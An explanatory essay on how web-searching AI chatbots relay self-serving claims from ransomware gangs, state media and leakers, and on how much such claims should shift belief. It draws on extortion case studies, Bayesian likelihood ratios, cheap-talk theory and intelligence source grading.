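# How AI systems should relay self-interested claims from hostile sources

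## What does a hostile source gain when an AI system repeats its claims?

Ransomware gangs, state media and people who leak documents all benefit when others repeat their public claims. A gang that says it has robbed a company wants the company to pay. A government that says its rival's army is collapsing wants voters and allies to act as if that were true. A claimant is a person, group or state that makes such a claim and benefits if it spreads or if people believe it. Claimants have long depended on newspapers and broadcasters to spread their claims. Now that chatbots search the web, AI systems help spread them too.

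Relaying a claim means telling someone that the claimant has made it, while asserting a claim means stating it as true on one's own account. "The gang says it stole the files" relays a claim, and removing "says it" turns the sentence into an assertion. Attribution is the wording that shows whose claim it is. A hedge, such as "reportedly" or "unconfirmed", lowers the stated certainty of a claim. Hedges don't replace attribution, though people often treat the two as interchangeable. "Hackers reportedly stole the files" has a hedge but no attribution, so a reader cannot tell whether the report came from the police or from the thief.

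Amplification means giving a claim more reach, prominence or credibility than the claimant alone gave it. Even careful relaying can amplify a claim. A front-page headline that reads "Gang says it robbed hospital" is true and properly attributed, but it also brings the gang readers it could not have reached by itself.

### How a claim gets into a chatbot's answer

When someone asks a web-searching chatbot about recent news, software turns the question into search queries, and a search engine returns pages. The system copies passages from some of those pages into the text that the language model reads alongside the question. The model writes its answer from those passages and from what it learned in training, usually adding links. Any of the passages may contain the claimant's words. They may come from a leak site, where an extortion gang names its victims and publishes, or threatens to publish,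 their data. Gangs mostly keep these sites on the anonymising Tor network, which ordinary search engines don't index, so the words more often come second-hand, from a news story, a social media post, a security company's blog or one of the automated trackers that copy gangs' lists of victims.

A claim can lose its attribution before a model reads it. In April 2026 an extortion gang called KryBit answered a rival, 0APT, with a leak-site entry headed "Some 0APT false claims". HookPhish's *Ransomware Group krybit Hits* (2026), a page that looks like the output of a template, described "Some 0APT false claims" as "a company operating in the US" that had fallen victim to a ransomware attack. The table underneath gives the company's region as "None". This kind of error is called attribution loss, where "X says that P" in the source becomes "P" in the summary.

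### An invented example: the hospital group

Suppose a gang posts on its leak site that it has stolen 4 million patient records from a hospital group. It shows 20 sample files and says it will publish everything after a seven-day deadline. The hospital group has confirmed only "an IT incident". A user asks a chatbot what happened.

In its post, the gang claims that it got in, that it copied data, that the data covers 4 million patients, and that it will publish the data in a week. It also implies that payment would prevent publication. Any of these claims could be true while the next is false. Twenty genuine patient files would be strong evidence that the gang copied something, but almost no evidence that it copied 4 million records.

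If the chatbot writes that hackers have stolen 4 million patient records, it presents the gang's sales pitch as fact. But a patient who might want to watch for fraudulent calls learns only what the hospital's press office chose to say if the chatbot writes just that the hospital group reports an IT incident.

### What extortion gangs want from publicity

Unlike most intruders, who try to stay hidden as long as they can, a ransomware gang has to announce itself eventually to get the victim to pay. For *Press and pressure*, written in late 2023, researchers at the security company Sophos went through gangs' leak sites and criminal forums to see how the gangs dealt with journalists. They found something close to a press operation. RansomHouse offered reporters information on a "PR Telegram channel" before it published officially. Vice Society had an FAQ for journalists and said it tried to reply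 within 24 hours. Rhysida's contact form listed journalists ahead of people who wanted to negotiate. The Play gang linked from its leak site to a news article about itself, and Vice Society thanked a reporter by name for putting it in a "Top 5".

Gangs publicise their claims partly to put pressure on the victim. A gang called Dunghill Leak warned that it would send the data of victims who didn't pay to the media, and Sophos saw similar threats in ransom notes from two other gangs. Karakurt published "press releases" attacking two organisations after negotiations broke down. *Turning the screws*, a later Sophos study, adds regulators and lawsuits to the legitimate institutions that gangs try to turn on their victims. More recently, Krebs on Security (2026) described a gang that threatens executives and their families while notifying journalists and regulators about the break-in. In the hospital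 example, every patient who hears that the records are gone and rings the switchboard adds a little to this pressure.

A hostile source can also gain a reputation that outlasts any one victim. *Hacking the Media*, a study by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a "ransomware trust paradox" in which a victim will pay only if it trusts the criminals to unlock its files. News coverage of earlier attacks helps build that trust, which is often misplaced. When police broke into the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, says that only 15% of its clients paid in theft-only cases in the second quarter of 2026, a historic low. As victims grow more sceptical, a third party that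 makes gangs sound serious presumably becomes more useful to them.

Third, publicity helps gangs recruit. Many gangs rent their software and brand to "affiliates", who carry out the break-ins and share the ransom, and affiliates want to join a gang that people fear. One of the three press releases that Sophos found on Karakurt's site advertised for new members. In 2025, people claiming to belong to DragonForce contacted the BBC about attacks on British retailers, and Recorded Future interprets this outreach as a service that the gang offers its affiliates.

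Much of this comes from the gangs' own sites, so it is good evidence of what they seek. What they gain is less certain, because neither company measured how much a given news story adds to the chance of payment.

### What states and leakers want

Gangs write down what they want from the press, but states and leakers seldom do. We have to infer their aims from their conduct, so the evidence is weaker.

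When an AI system repeats a state's claim, the claim reaches people who would never open the state's own outlets, and it gains authority by coming from a source they already trust. The state can also gain by creating doubt, even if nobody believes its claim. A ministry that answers reports of an air strike on a market with several incompatible explanations succeeds if readers conclude that nobody can know what happened. An AI answer that gives every version equal space and doesn't assess the evidence helps create that doubt. State-sponsored operators already use generative AI to produce false news articles cheaply, according to Recorded Future. Sites such as the Pravda network, which republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk, may put such articles where chatbots will find them.

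Leakers gain control over what gets discussed because they choose which documents to release, when to release them, and which to withhold. The documents may well be genuine, as the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked in 2016 largely were. An AI system that summarises a leaked archive accurately still lets the leaker choose what it discusses.

### How often gangs' claims turn out to be false

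Nobody has a trustworthy rate for how often ransomware gangs' claims are true, because it is hard to find out what happened to each listed victim. There are plenty of claims to check. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) counts 2,279 victims that 91 gangs posted between April and June 2026, the largest number of active gangs in any quarter the company has tracked.

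Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* for 2025 recorded 7,419 attacks, of which the targets confirmed 1,173, or about 16%. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) recorded 2,200 for the first quarter of 2026, of which 193, or about 9%, were confirmed. The rest are not necessarily lies, since many organisations say nothing if they can avoid it and confirmations probably take months to come in. Even a confirmation establishes only that an attack took place, and doesn't verify the gang's account of what it stole.

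Even investigators with access to case files often cannot tell whether ransomware attackers stole data. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, examined 452 attacks from the records of the Dutch police and an incident response company. They believed that the attackers had taken data in 49.6% of cases, but in many of the others they could not say, even in hindsight. Attackers have a financial reason to claim theft regardless. The opening demand averaged about €2.96 million where the researchers thought data had been taken and about €467,000 where they did not, though differences between the victims may explain part of that gap. The researchers then modelled the extortion as a signalling game, in which only the attacker knows whether it has the data, and it decides what to say before the victim decides whether to pay. With realistic values,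 the model suggests that criminals will tend to claim theft whether or not it happened.

0APT is the clearest case of outright invention. The gang appeared in late January 2026 and claimed more than 200 victims in about a week, according to GuidePoint Security's *GRITREP* (2026). Some of the company names were generic inventions and others belonged to real organisations. Lists of supposedly stolen files were larger than 20 gigabytes, while GuidePoint's analysts would expect less than 10 megabytes. Other researchers concluded that the gang's site was probably sending random data to anyone who tried to download the evidence. At least two of the named organisations investigated in depth and found no intrusion. In April a rival gang, KryBit, broke into 0APT's server and published its logs. Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026) concludes from the logs that 0APT made up all of its initial victims,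 more than 190 by Halcyon's count, and ran the site from an Android phone. KryBit had its own reasons to humiliate 0APT, but the logs fit what the defenders had already found.

GuidePoint's analysts suggest several motives for 0APT's fabricated claims, including the fees that would-be affiliates paid to join. 0APT at first asked for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an earlier fake gang, Mogilevich, claimed to have cheated other criminals out of at least $85,000. Intel 471's *Likely fake ransomware operator 0APT causes panic* (2026) describes how some real companies reportedly began emergency procedures after seeing their names on 0APT's site. The false entries also distorted victim counts. Bitdefender's *Claimed Twice* (2026) reports 3,014 claimed victims on leak sites in the first quarter of 2026, up about 15% on the year before. Without 0APT's 549 entries, the total is 2,465, a fall of about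 6%.

Recycled data is more common. In March 2025 a group calling itself Babuk2 listed many victims that other gangs had already hit, according to GBHackers. In August 2026 a seller on a hacking forum claimed to have more than 800,000 employee records from Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, and attached a sample of about 6,000. The company replied that the data "appears to be" over four years old and that it had found no credible evidence of a breach. Gandharv (2026), in *TCS Says Leaked Employee Data ‘Appears To Be’ Over Four Years Old*, points out that the company did not say that no breach had occurred, or explain how it had arrived at the data's age. HCLTech, a competitor, gave a similar answer to a hacker's claim that same week, according to Business Standard's *No evidence of data breach, impact on clients after hacker claim* (2026). Sometimes hackers attribute real data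 to the wrong company. When hackers offered what they said was data from the Czech internet company Seznam.cz in 2026, the company said it belonged to a different Czech firm, according to Sedlák's *Hackeři prý napadli Seznam.cz*.

Many other claims inflate something that did happen. Recorded Future collects several:

- LockBit announced in 2024, after the police operation against it, that it had breached the US Federal Reserve. The data came from a much smaller bank.
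- The seller known as IntelBroker advertised T-Mobile "source codes" that turned out to be previously stolen data, and Apple "internal source code" that turned out to be settings for two office tools.
- In 2025 a seller claimed data on 6 million users of Oracle's cloud service. Researchers found that the vast majority was old, recycled or fabricated. The asking price fell from $65,000 to $11,000 in three weeks, and Oracle still faced at least two class-action lawsuits.

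A newer example involves ShinyHunters, a prolific extortion group, and ReliaQuest, a security company that had been investigating it. In August 2026 the group posted what looked like screenshots of the company's login dashboard with the taunt "Who's hunting who?" Muncaster (2026), in *ReliaQuest Rejects Compromise Claims After ShinyHunters Incident*, reports the company's account that a caller had tricked one employee into approving a login, which gave the attacker a brief, view-only session and no access to customer data. ReliaQuest said claims that it had been compromised were false. SOCRadar, another security company, agreed that the posts did not substantiate a breach. Yet the attacker had gained some access, and whether that counts as a compromise depends on how the person using the word defines it.

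These cases are hand-picked, mostly from companies that sell protection against ransomware, so they are weak evidence about frequencies. They do suggest that "true or false?" is often too coarse a question. In these cases, the rebuttal often comes from the victim, which has customers and a share price to protect. Corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the claimant, is worth more when that source does not depend on the victim either.

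### When the truth serves the claimant too

A hostile source can gain from having even its true claims repeated, so fact-checking alone does not settle how an AI system should relay them. Events in September 2026 illustrate this. On 22 September ShinyHunters announced that it had broken into the FBI. Reuters' *ShinyHunters hackers say they breached FBI* (2026) was careful to write that the group "says" it has breached the bureau and "claims" to have stolen data on thousands of employees. The next day Arntz (2026), in *ShinyHunters claims FBI breach was revenge for “false” report*, reported that the group wanted the bureau to retract a warning about its tactics. On 28 September the group said it would not publish the data and had never meant to. Cox (2026), in *FBI Hackers Say They Won’t Publish Massive Trove of FBI Employee Data*, treats the theft as real. DiMolfetta (2026), in *ShinyHunters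 says it won’t publish FBI data*, reports that the group's statement called the incident a "marketing campaign".

If that description is right, the purpose of the campaign was to get accurate stories published. From each one, readers learned that the group could rob the FBI and had a grievance. The promise not to publish is also self-serving, since it presents the thieves as principled. The Royal gang had tried the same thing years earlier in a "FOR IMMEDIATE RELEASE" announcement that it would delete a school's data to show its commitment to "ethical data management".

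Suppose everything on the leak site in the hospital example is true. A chatbot that tells patients so is accurate and helps them, but it also adds to the pressure on the hospital to pay. No wording removes that effect entirely. The chatbot can reduce it by leaving out details that are far more useful to the gang than to patients. Patients need to know what kind of records may have leaked and from which years. They have much less use for the countdown, the gang's boasts about its skill, and the address of its site.

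### When the user learns nothing

An AI system could avoid all of this by declining to repeat what criminals and propagandists say, but it could then withhold information that victims need. In June 2026 a new gang, Icarus, stole customer data from Klue, a software company, exposing many of Klue's business customers. Someone reportedly paid a ransom to have the data deleted, but Coveware says a second criminal group also had the victims' names and samples of the data. Those customers had good reason to want to know about the second group, even if the information came from criminals.

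An AI system that won't mention a claim also can't debunk it. An employee of a company on 0APT's list who asked a chatbot about it in February 2026 needed to learn that the claim existed, that the gang had offered no credible proof, and that several security companies thought it was a fake. A user who gets a refusal will probably look elsewhere, and may land on a page like HookPhish's. Silence also isn't neutral between the parties. In the hospital example, it leaves unchallenged the phrase "an IT incident", which the hospital chose with its own interests in mind.

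### What changes when an AI system does the relaying

Newspapers have long faced this problem, but an editor decides once whether to run a story, while a chatbot answers on request, often to someone who has already seen the claim. If a user asks "Why did the hospital lose 4 million records?", repeating the gang's claim gives it little extra reach, but the chatbot can make it more credible by accepting the premise. If the user asks only whether there is any news about the hospital, the chatbot has to choose whether to bring up the claim, which is more like an editor's decision.

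A chatbot also presents claims from different sources in the same style, so often only the attribution separates the gang's figure from the hospital's statement or a reporter's findings. On a news site, the headline, byline, quotation marks and outlet's name all help show who is talking. A reader who doesn't follow the links in a chatbot's answer will not discover that the source for "4 million" was an automated tracker copying the leak site.

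The source also benefits from the scale at which a model repeats its claims. When twenty newsrooms cover a breach, some will get it wrong and others won't, and a reader may notice the disagreement. But a widely used model that often omits "the gang says" will tend to omit it for everyone who asks, in private conversations that the hospital and other outsiders can't see and correct.

Hostile sources will probably adapt their claims to AI systems. Recorded Future's *Dealing with AI-Generated Extortion* describes 0APT's leaked data as made up with generative AI and names a second group, ALP-001, that surfaced in March 2026 with data that may also have been AI-generated. False claims are becoming easier to repeat as well as to fabricate. More than a week after 0APT appeared, GuidePoint Security found that some threat intelligence sources were still calling it "an emerging sophisticated ransomware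 group", possibly because of unchecked AI-generated content. A chatbot searching for the gang then could have found several pages that seemed to confirm one another but all relied on the claims of whoever ran the gang's site.

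## How much should a self-interested claim change what one believes?

A claim is evidence of its own truth only if the claimant would be less likely to make it if it were false. If a gang would announce a theft whether or not it had stolen anything, the announcement gives nobody a reason to change their mind. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't bear on the claim. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, more strongly the higher it is, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

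To use the ratio, one starts with a prior, meaning how probable the claim seemed before the evidence arrived, and writes it as odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 correspond to a 50% chance, and odds of 14 to a chance of 14 in 15.

### The hospital claim in numbers

Suppose that before the gang posted anything about the hospital group, there was a 20% chance it had stolen patient data. (All the probabilities in the hospital example are made up to show the arithmetic.) Suppose also that the gang would claim a theft with probability 0.8 if it had the data and 0.2 if it did not. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds of a theft rise from 0.25 to 1, and belief in it rises from 20% to 50%.

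Now suppose the gang habitually bluffs and would claim a theft with probability 0.8 even if it had stolen nothing. The ratio is 1, so belief stays at 20%. The two cases differ in how likely the gang would be to claim a theft if it had stolen nothing. Nobody can learn that by reading the post more closely, because the wording could be identical in both cases.

Real gangs are probably closer to the bluffer. The signalling game of Meurs and colleagues also suggests this, and in it this kind of bluffing leaves the victim's belief unchanged. The signal can be a bare assertion, a list of files or a few samples. If the victim would pay to recover its files anyway, an attacker with no data gains by faking such proof whenever the faking costs less than αT, where α is the prior chance of theft and T is the damage to the victim's reputation if its data leaked.

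Weak evidence for a claim doesn't make the claim improbable. The same researchers set α at 0.6 for a typical ransomware attack, so a victim who learns nothing from the gang's post should still think theft more likely than not. The victim shouldn't conclude that the data is probably safe just because gangs lie.

Better evidence can change belief a lot. In the 50% case, someone other than the gang might verify that the 20 sample files match real patients and contain entries too recent to come from an older breach. If a gang that had robbed the hospital would produce such files with probability 0.7, and a gang that hadn't would do so with probability 0.05, perhaps by buying them from another thief, the likelihood ratio is 14 and belief rises to about 93%. If the gang's word had been worth nothing, leaving belief at 20%, the same samples would have raised it to about 78%. The samples change belief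 more than the gang's word does, but only because they are verified and fresh, since a gang can attach recycled records to a false claim about as easily as to a true one.

Meurs and colleagues describe six real negotiations that fit this pattern. In four of them, the attackers only claimed to have taken data, and none of the victims was convinced. Two of those four paid anyway because they had no adequate backups. In the other two, the attackers sent lists of files. One victim believed them and paid to prevent publication, even though it had backups. The other read the list, decided the files were unimportant and refused to pay, and the gang published them.

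### Why the samples say little about 4 million

The 93% applies to the claim that the gang copied patient data. A figure for the claim that it copied 4 million records requires a separate assessment of how the evidence bears on that claim.

Suppose that, if there was a theft, there is a 30% chance that the gang took the whole database of 4 million records and a 70% chance that it took only 40,000. Either set contains plenty of genuine files, so the gang would produce 20 of them with probability 0.7 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the chance that a theft included the whole database stays at 30%. The overall chance that the gang stole 4 million records is then 0.93 × 0.30, or about 28%. Given the post and the samples, it is very probable that a theft happened, but the claim about its size is probably false.

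The gang's sample files are weak evidence of how much data it has, more because the gang chose them than because there are so few. If the hospital chose 20 patients at random and the gang could produce all their records, that would be strong evidence of how much it has, because a gang with only half the database would pass this test about once in a million tries.

The gang's other claims need evidence of their own. How it has treated earlier deadlines is evidence of whether it will publish in a week, and how it has treated victims who paid is evidence of what payment would achieve. Police found supposedly deleted data on LockBit's servers, which is a reason to doubt that payment would prevent publication.

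### When talk is free

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false, and the listener cannot check it. The classic analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In its model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender will reveal only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The closer their interests are, the more the messages can convey.

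A version in *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), from a graduate course at MIT, shows why. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to act on the true number, and the sender wants the receiver to act as if the number were higher by b. The sender can't credibly report the exact number, because if the receiver believed such reports, the sender would inflate them.

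A rough report can still convey information if b is small. Say b is 0.1 and the sender reports only whether the number is below or above 0.3. The receiver acts on the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like the receiver to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either report. Senders who see lower numbers prefer to say "below", and those who see higher ones prefer "above". In Wolitzky's equations, the boundary between the two messages is 1/2 − 2b. It reaches zero when b is 1/4, and at that value or higher the sender's words convey nothing.

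An extortion gang is an extreme case because it wants the hospital to pay whether or not its claims are true. Wolitzky gives an example in which the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender always prefers the same one, so no message can be informative.

A seller who only wants to make a sale can still credibly say which of its two products is better, because it doesn't care which one the customer buys. In Wolitzky's example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a gang might be believable about a detail in which it has no stake, such as whether it got in with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. But Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, since even a slight preference between the products could determine what the seller says. A gang may well prefer whichever account embarrasses the hospital more.

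Real claimants usually face some penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as one end of a continuum, with information that a sender can withhold but not falsify at the other end. A gang that wants future victims to trust it has some reason not to be caught bluffing, so its claims may deserve a little weight. That reason is much weaker for a gang that plans to vanish after a month.

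Making lies more expensive can increase criminals' profits. In one example from Meurs and colleagues, raising the cost of a false signal from 2.5 to 7.5 units raises the criminals' expected profit from 3.95 to 4.95. Bluffers drop out, so victims believe the gangs that do have data and pay them more.

### What silence implies

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) examines the other end of the continuum. A salesman knows several facts about a product and can show or conceal each one, but he can't misreport them. If buyers can tell when he is holding something back, they should assume that whatever he conceals is bad. A salesman with an excellent product will therefore show everything. Buyers can then infer that a salesman who conceals something has a product that is good at best, so a salesman with a good product will show everything too. The same reasoning applies to each lower level of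 quality, until only the salesman with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosure.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. It is sensible to read a gang's samples the same way. If all 20 files are appointment letters from one clinic, the gang probably doesn't have psychiatric notes from the whole hospital group, because it would have shown some.

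But silence is this revealing only if the sender always has the information, the other side knows that it does, and the sender loses nothing by disclosing it (Duke University lecture slides, 2025). None of these is safe to assume in the hospital example. The gang could lose the ransom by offering proof, since a victim who sees a file list may decide the data isn't worth paying for. Some attackers also keep quiet about real thefts because they would rather sell the data.

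The hospital may say only "an IT incident" because it doesn't yet know more. Attackers delete logs, and monitoring systems are often badly configured. The hospital may also have a good reason to say little even if nothing embarrassing happened. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2023) models attackers who can't tell how valuable the stolen files are to the victim. In its examples, this ignorance reduces the attackers' profit by between nothing and more than 20%. A hospital that publicly described how sensitive the files were would help the gang set its ransom.

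So the hospital's vagueness is some evidence of theft, but not much. People generally seem to infer too little from withheld information, though, rather than too much. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, at least without repeated feedback. Someone reading 20 sample files may likewise not think about what is missing.

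### Why admissions count for more

A statement that hurts the speaker is usually better evidence than one that helps, because the speaker has less reason to make it if it is false. Suppose the gang says it failed to reach the hospital's psychiatric notes. A gang that had failed might admit it one time in ten, while a gang that had the notes might deny having them one time in a hundred. The statement is unlikely in either case, but it is ten times as likely if the gang failed.

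American courts rely on this idea. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) admits some out-of-court statements so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. In a criminal case, the rule also requires corroborating circumstances if the statement exposes the speaker to criminal liability.

In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court said that "even reasonable people who are not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. The Court refused to extend this trust to the rest of a confession, noting that mixing falsehood with self-incriminating truth is an effective way to lie. Similarly, a gang's admission that it missed the psychiatric notes does not make its figure of 4 million more credible.

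A leak-site post doesn't deserve the credit that courts give to confessions, even though on its face it confesses to a serious crime. An anonymous gang abroad runs little extra risk by posting it and hopes to profit from it. The credit a confession deserves depends on whether making it could harm that particular speaker.

### Reasoning back from motives

So far the likelihood ratios have come from guesses about how the gang behaves. A model by the psychologist Kerem Oktar and colleagues derives them from the speaker's motives. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* sets out the model in three steps. The model describes how an ideal reasoner would exercise motivational vigilance, which means adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's intentions and incentives.

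The first step is what the speaker wants. If the listener takes an action a, the speaker values the result at

R(a) = λR_L(a) + (1 − λ)R_S(a)

Here R_L(a) is the listener's reward from the action, R_S(a) is the speaker's reward, and λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, which ranges from 0 (the speaker cares only about itself) to 1 (it cares only about the listener).

The second step is what the speaker says. The probability that it chooses an utterance u is

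P(u) ∝ exp[β Σ_a R(a) π(a | u)]

The term π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes words at face value, would take action a after hearing u. Summing over all the actions open to the listener (Σ_a) gives the reward the speaker can expect from saying u. The number β (beta) measures how consistently the speaker picks the words that serve it best, and when β is 0 the speaker talks at random. The function exp is the exponential, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to make the probabilities of all possible utterances add up to 1.

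In the third step, a vigilant listener works backwards from the utterance:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P(u | R_L, R_S, λ) × P(R_L) × P(R_S) × P(λ)

This formula applies Bayes' theorem again. The left side is what the listener should now believe about its own rewards. The first term on the right comes from the second step, and the other three are the listener's prior beliefs about its own rewards, the speaker's rewards and the speaker's benevolence. A listener who is unsure about the speaker's rewards or benevolence averages over the possibilities.

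To apply this to the hospital, assume generously that paying is the right choice if the gang has the data and the wrong one if it doesn't. The right choice is worth 1 to the hospital and the wrong choice 0. The gang gets 1 if the hospital pays and 0 if it refuses. A naive hospital pays if the gang claims a theft and refuses if the gang says nothing. With β set at 2, the model gives these results:

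| Benevolence (λ) | Chance of claim if theft | Chance of claim if no theft | Likelihood ratio | Belief in theft, from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1 | 20% |

The bottom row shows the habitual bluffer. A purely selfish speaker who gains from a claim whether or not it is true will make it equally often either way, so hearing it should not change what one believes.

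Oktar and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 626 American adults judged recommendations for credit cards, houses or medicines from people who varied in how close they were to the participant and how much they stood to earn from the advice. Participants trusted the advice less as the speaker's reward rose, but the reward mattered less when they thought the speaker cared about them. The model's average predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.94 or higher in all three settings. A much simpler rule, benevolence minus incentive, explained about as much of the variation, so this experiment alone doesn't show that people do anything close to the full calculation. The case for using the model as a standard rests on the probability theory behind it rather than on how people reason. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives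 Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the model as a benchmark for AI systems.

### Ten articles and one leak-site post

One can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the theft happened, learning about one piece doesn't help us predict the others. Suppose ten news sites report that the gang has robbed the hospital. A reader who gives each article the same ratio as the gang's own claim, 4, would multiply the odds by 4 ten times, or by about a million. This would raise the reader's belief from 20% to 99.9996%.

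If all ten articles rest on the gang's post, counting them as further evidence is a serious mistake. Sites that write up every post would have published whether the gang was telling the truth or bluffing. Given the post, the likelihood ratio for the ten articles together is therefore 1, and belief stays at the 50% that the post alone justified.

In practice, the articles may add a little evidence. Some reporters drop a story if a phone call makes them doubt it, so a published story is slightly more likely if the theft is real. But if ten reporters call the same hospital press office and all get the same "no comment", their calls together count as only one check. An article adds a lot only if its author learned something that didn't come from the gang, for instance by reaching patients named in the samples and confirming their details.

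Dependence can be hard to spot in expert opinions as well. Meurs and colleagues quote an incident response company that found no forensic evidence of data theft in one case but added that the group was "well known for exfiltrating data". The remark is reasonable as a point about the prior, but a group's reputation comes partly from its own leak site. A reader who counts the remark as forensic support for the gang's claim may therefore be counting the gang's word twice. Similarly, two security companies that examine the same 20 files can both correctly judge them genuine without adding any evidence for the figure of 4 million.

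### Is this an ad hominem fallacy?

Discounting a claim because a criminal profits from it can look like the ad hominem fallacy of rejecting an argument because of who makes it.

The rule against ad hominem reasoning applies to arguments that a listener can assess without trusting the speaker. If a gang publishes a proof that the hospital's encryption is flawed, an expert can check the proof, and the gang's motives don't matter. The claim "We have 4 million records" is testimony. It gives the listener nothing to check, so its value as evidence depends on how the speaker came to say it, including the speaker's motives. When the gang backs its claim with samples that outsiders verify, its motives matter much less, and belief in the hospital example rises to 93% even though the source is still a criminal gang. Intelligence services grade the source and the information separately, using a letter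 for the source and a number for the information.

It is a fallacy to conclude that the claim is false because the gang made it. Discounting for motive lowers the likelihood ratio towards 1, at which belief stays at the prior. The ratio falls below 1 only if the gang is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. This can happen if, for instance, a gang with real data prefers to negotiate in private and goes public mainly when it has no data, but showing this requires evidence about the gang.

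An incentive doesn't always count against a speaker. In the second experiment by Oktar and colleagues, with 555 participants, the speaker and the listener gained together, for example by splitting a credit card bonus. People trusted the advice more as the speaker's reward rose, as the model predicted, while the crude rule predicted the opposite in all three settings. The researchers had excluded another 83 people who didn't grasp that the rewards were linked, so the result describes only people who understood the incentives.

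### Victims, governments and security companies have interests too

The hospital wants to keep its patients and avoid lawsuits. Governments want to look competent, and security companies sell more when people are frightened. In *Persuasion*, Della Vigna and Gentzkow point out that even supposedly neutral third parties, such as media firms and financial analysts, have "complex incentives" that may diverge from their audience's. If motive is a reason to discount a claim, it seems one should discount everyone's claims and end up believing nothing.

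One should apply the same test to everybody, but its result depends on the statement. Suppose the hospital says it has found no evidence of theft. It might say this with probability 0.8 if there was no theft and 0.4 if there was, since it may not have looked hard or may be choosing its words. The statement therefore halves the odds of theft, so someone who thought theft was 50% likely should now think it 33% likely. If the hospital instead confirms the theft, that nearly settles the matter, because a hospital almost never announces a data theft that didn't happen and so is far more likely to confirm a real one. The hospital has the same interests in both cases, and they make its denial weaker evidence and its confirmation stronger evidence.

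Security companies also have an interest in what they report. A company that sells protection gains if a new gang sounds formidable, so its warning should be discounted somewhat. If it finds instead that the gang is a fake, it gives up a frightening story, so that finding should be discounted less, although debunking also brings publicity.

Opposed interests can even help reveal the truth. In theory, if the public believes that the gang took 4 million records when it took 40,000, the hospital gains by proving the lower figure. If the public believes that the gang took nothing, the gang gains by proving that it took 40,000. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the argument, the parties disclose everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. The result assumes that the parties can prove what they say, but a hospital whose logs are gone can't prove that 3,960,000 records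 are safe.

The listener's own knowledge also matters. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decision-maker who understands the parties' preferences and knows which facts are relevant may not need competing sources. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between sources is not generally enough. A patient is in roughly that position when reading the gang's figure next to the hospital's statement, with no indication of what either side stands to gain or has been able to prove.

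## How do intelligence services grade sources, and does it work?

Intelligence services routinely pass on the claims of paid informants, defectors and enemy officials to readers who can't question the source themselves. To tell the reader how far to trust each report, many services attach a grade, usually a letter for the source and a number for the particular piece of information. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed this scheme, usually called the Admiralty Code, early in the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it.

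| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

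The letter depends mostly on the source's record. Under the 2003 NATO definitions, reproduced in Dragos's *STANAG 2511*, an A source is "tried and trusted", while a B source has succeeded before but leaves some doubt. A source that nobody has used before gets an F, which means only that its reliability is unknown.

The number depends on how the information compares with what else the service knows. A report that contradicts earlier reporting gets a 5, and one too novel to compare with anything gets a 6. A report gets a 1 only if a different source supports it.

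The rules require graders to choose the letter and the number independently, so that the source's reliability doesn't make a true report look false or a false one look true. In terms of likelihood ratios, the letter indicates roughly how much weight to give the source's word, and the number indicates how likely the claim is given the other evidence. The code has no formula for combining them.

British police use a simpler scheme called 3x5x2. The College of Policing's *Intelligence report* sets out three source grades (reliable, untested and not reliable), five letter grades for the information, and two codes that control who may receive it. An officer who marks a source "not reliable" has to give reasons, and the guidance lists motive as one of them.

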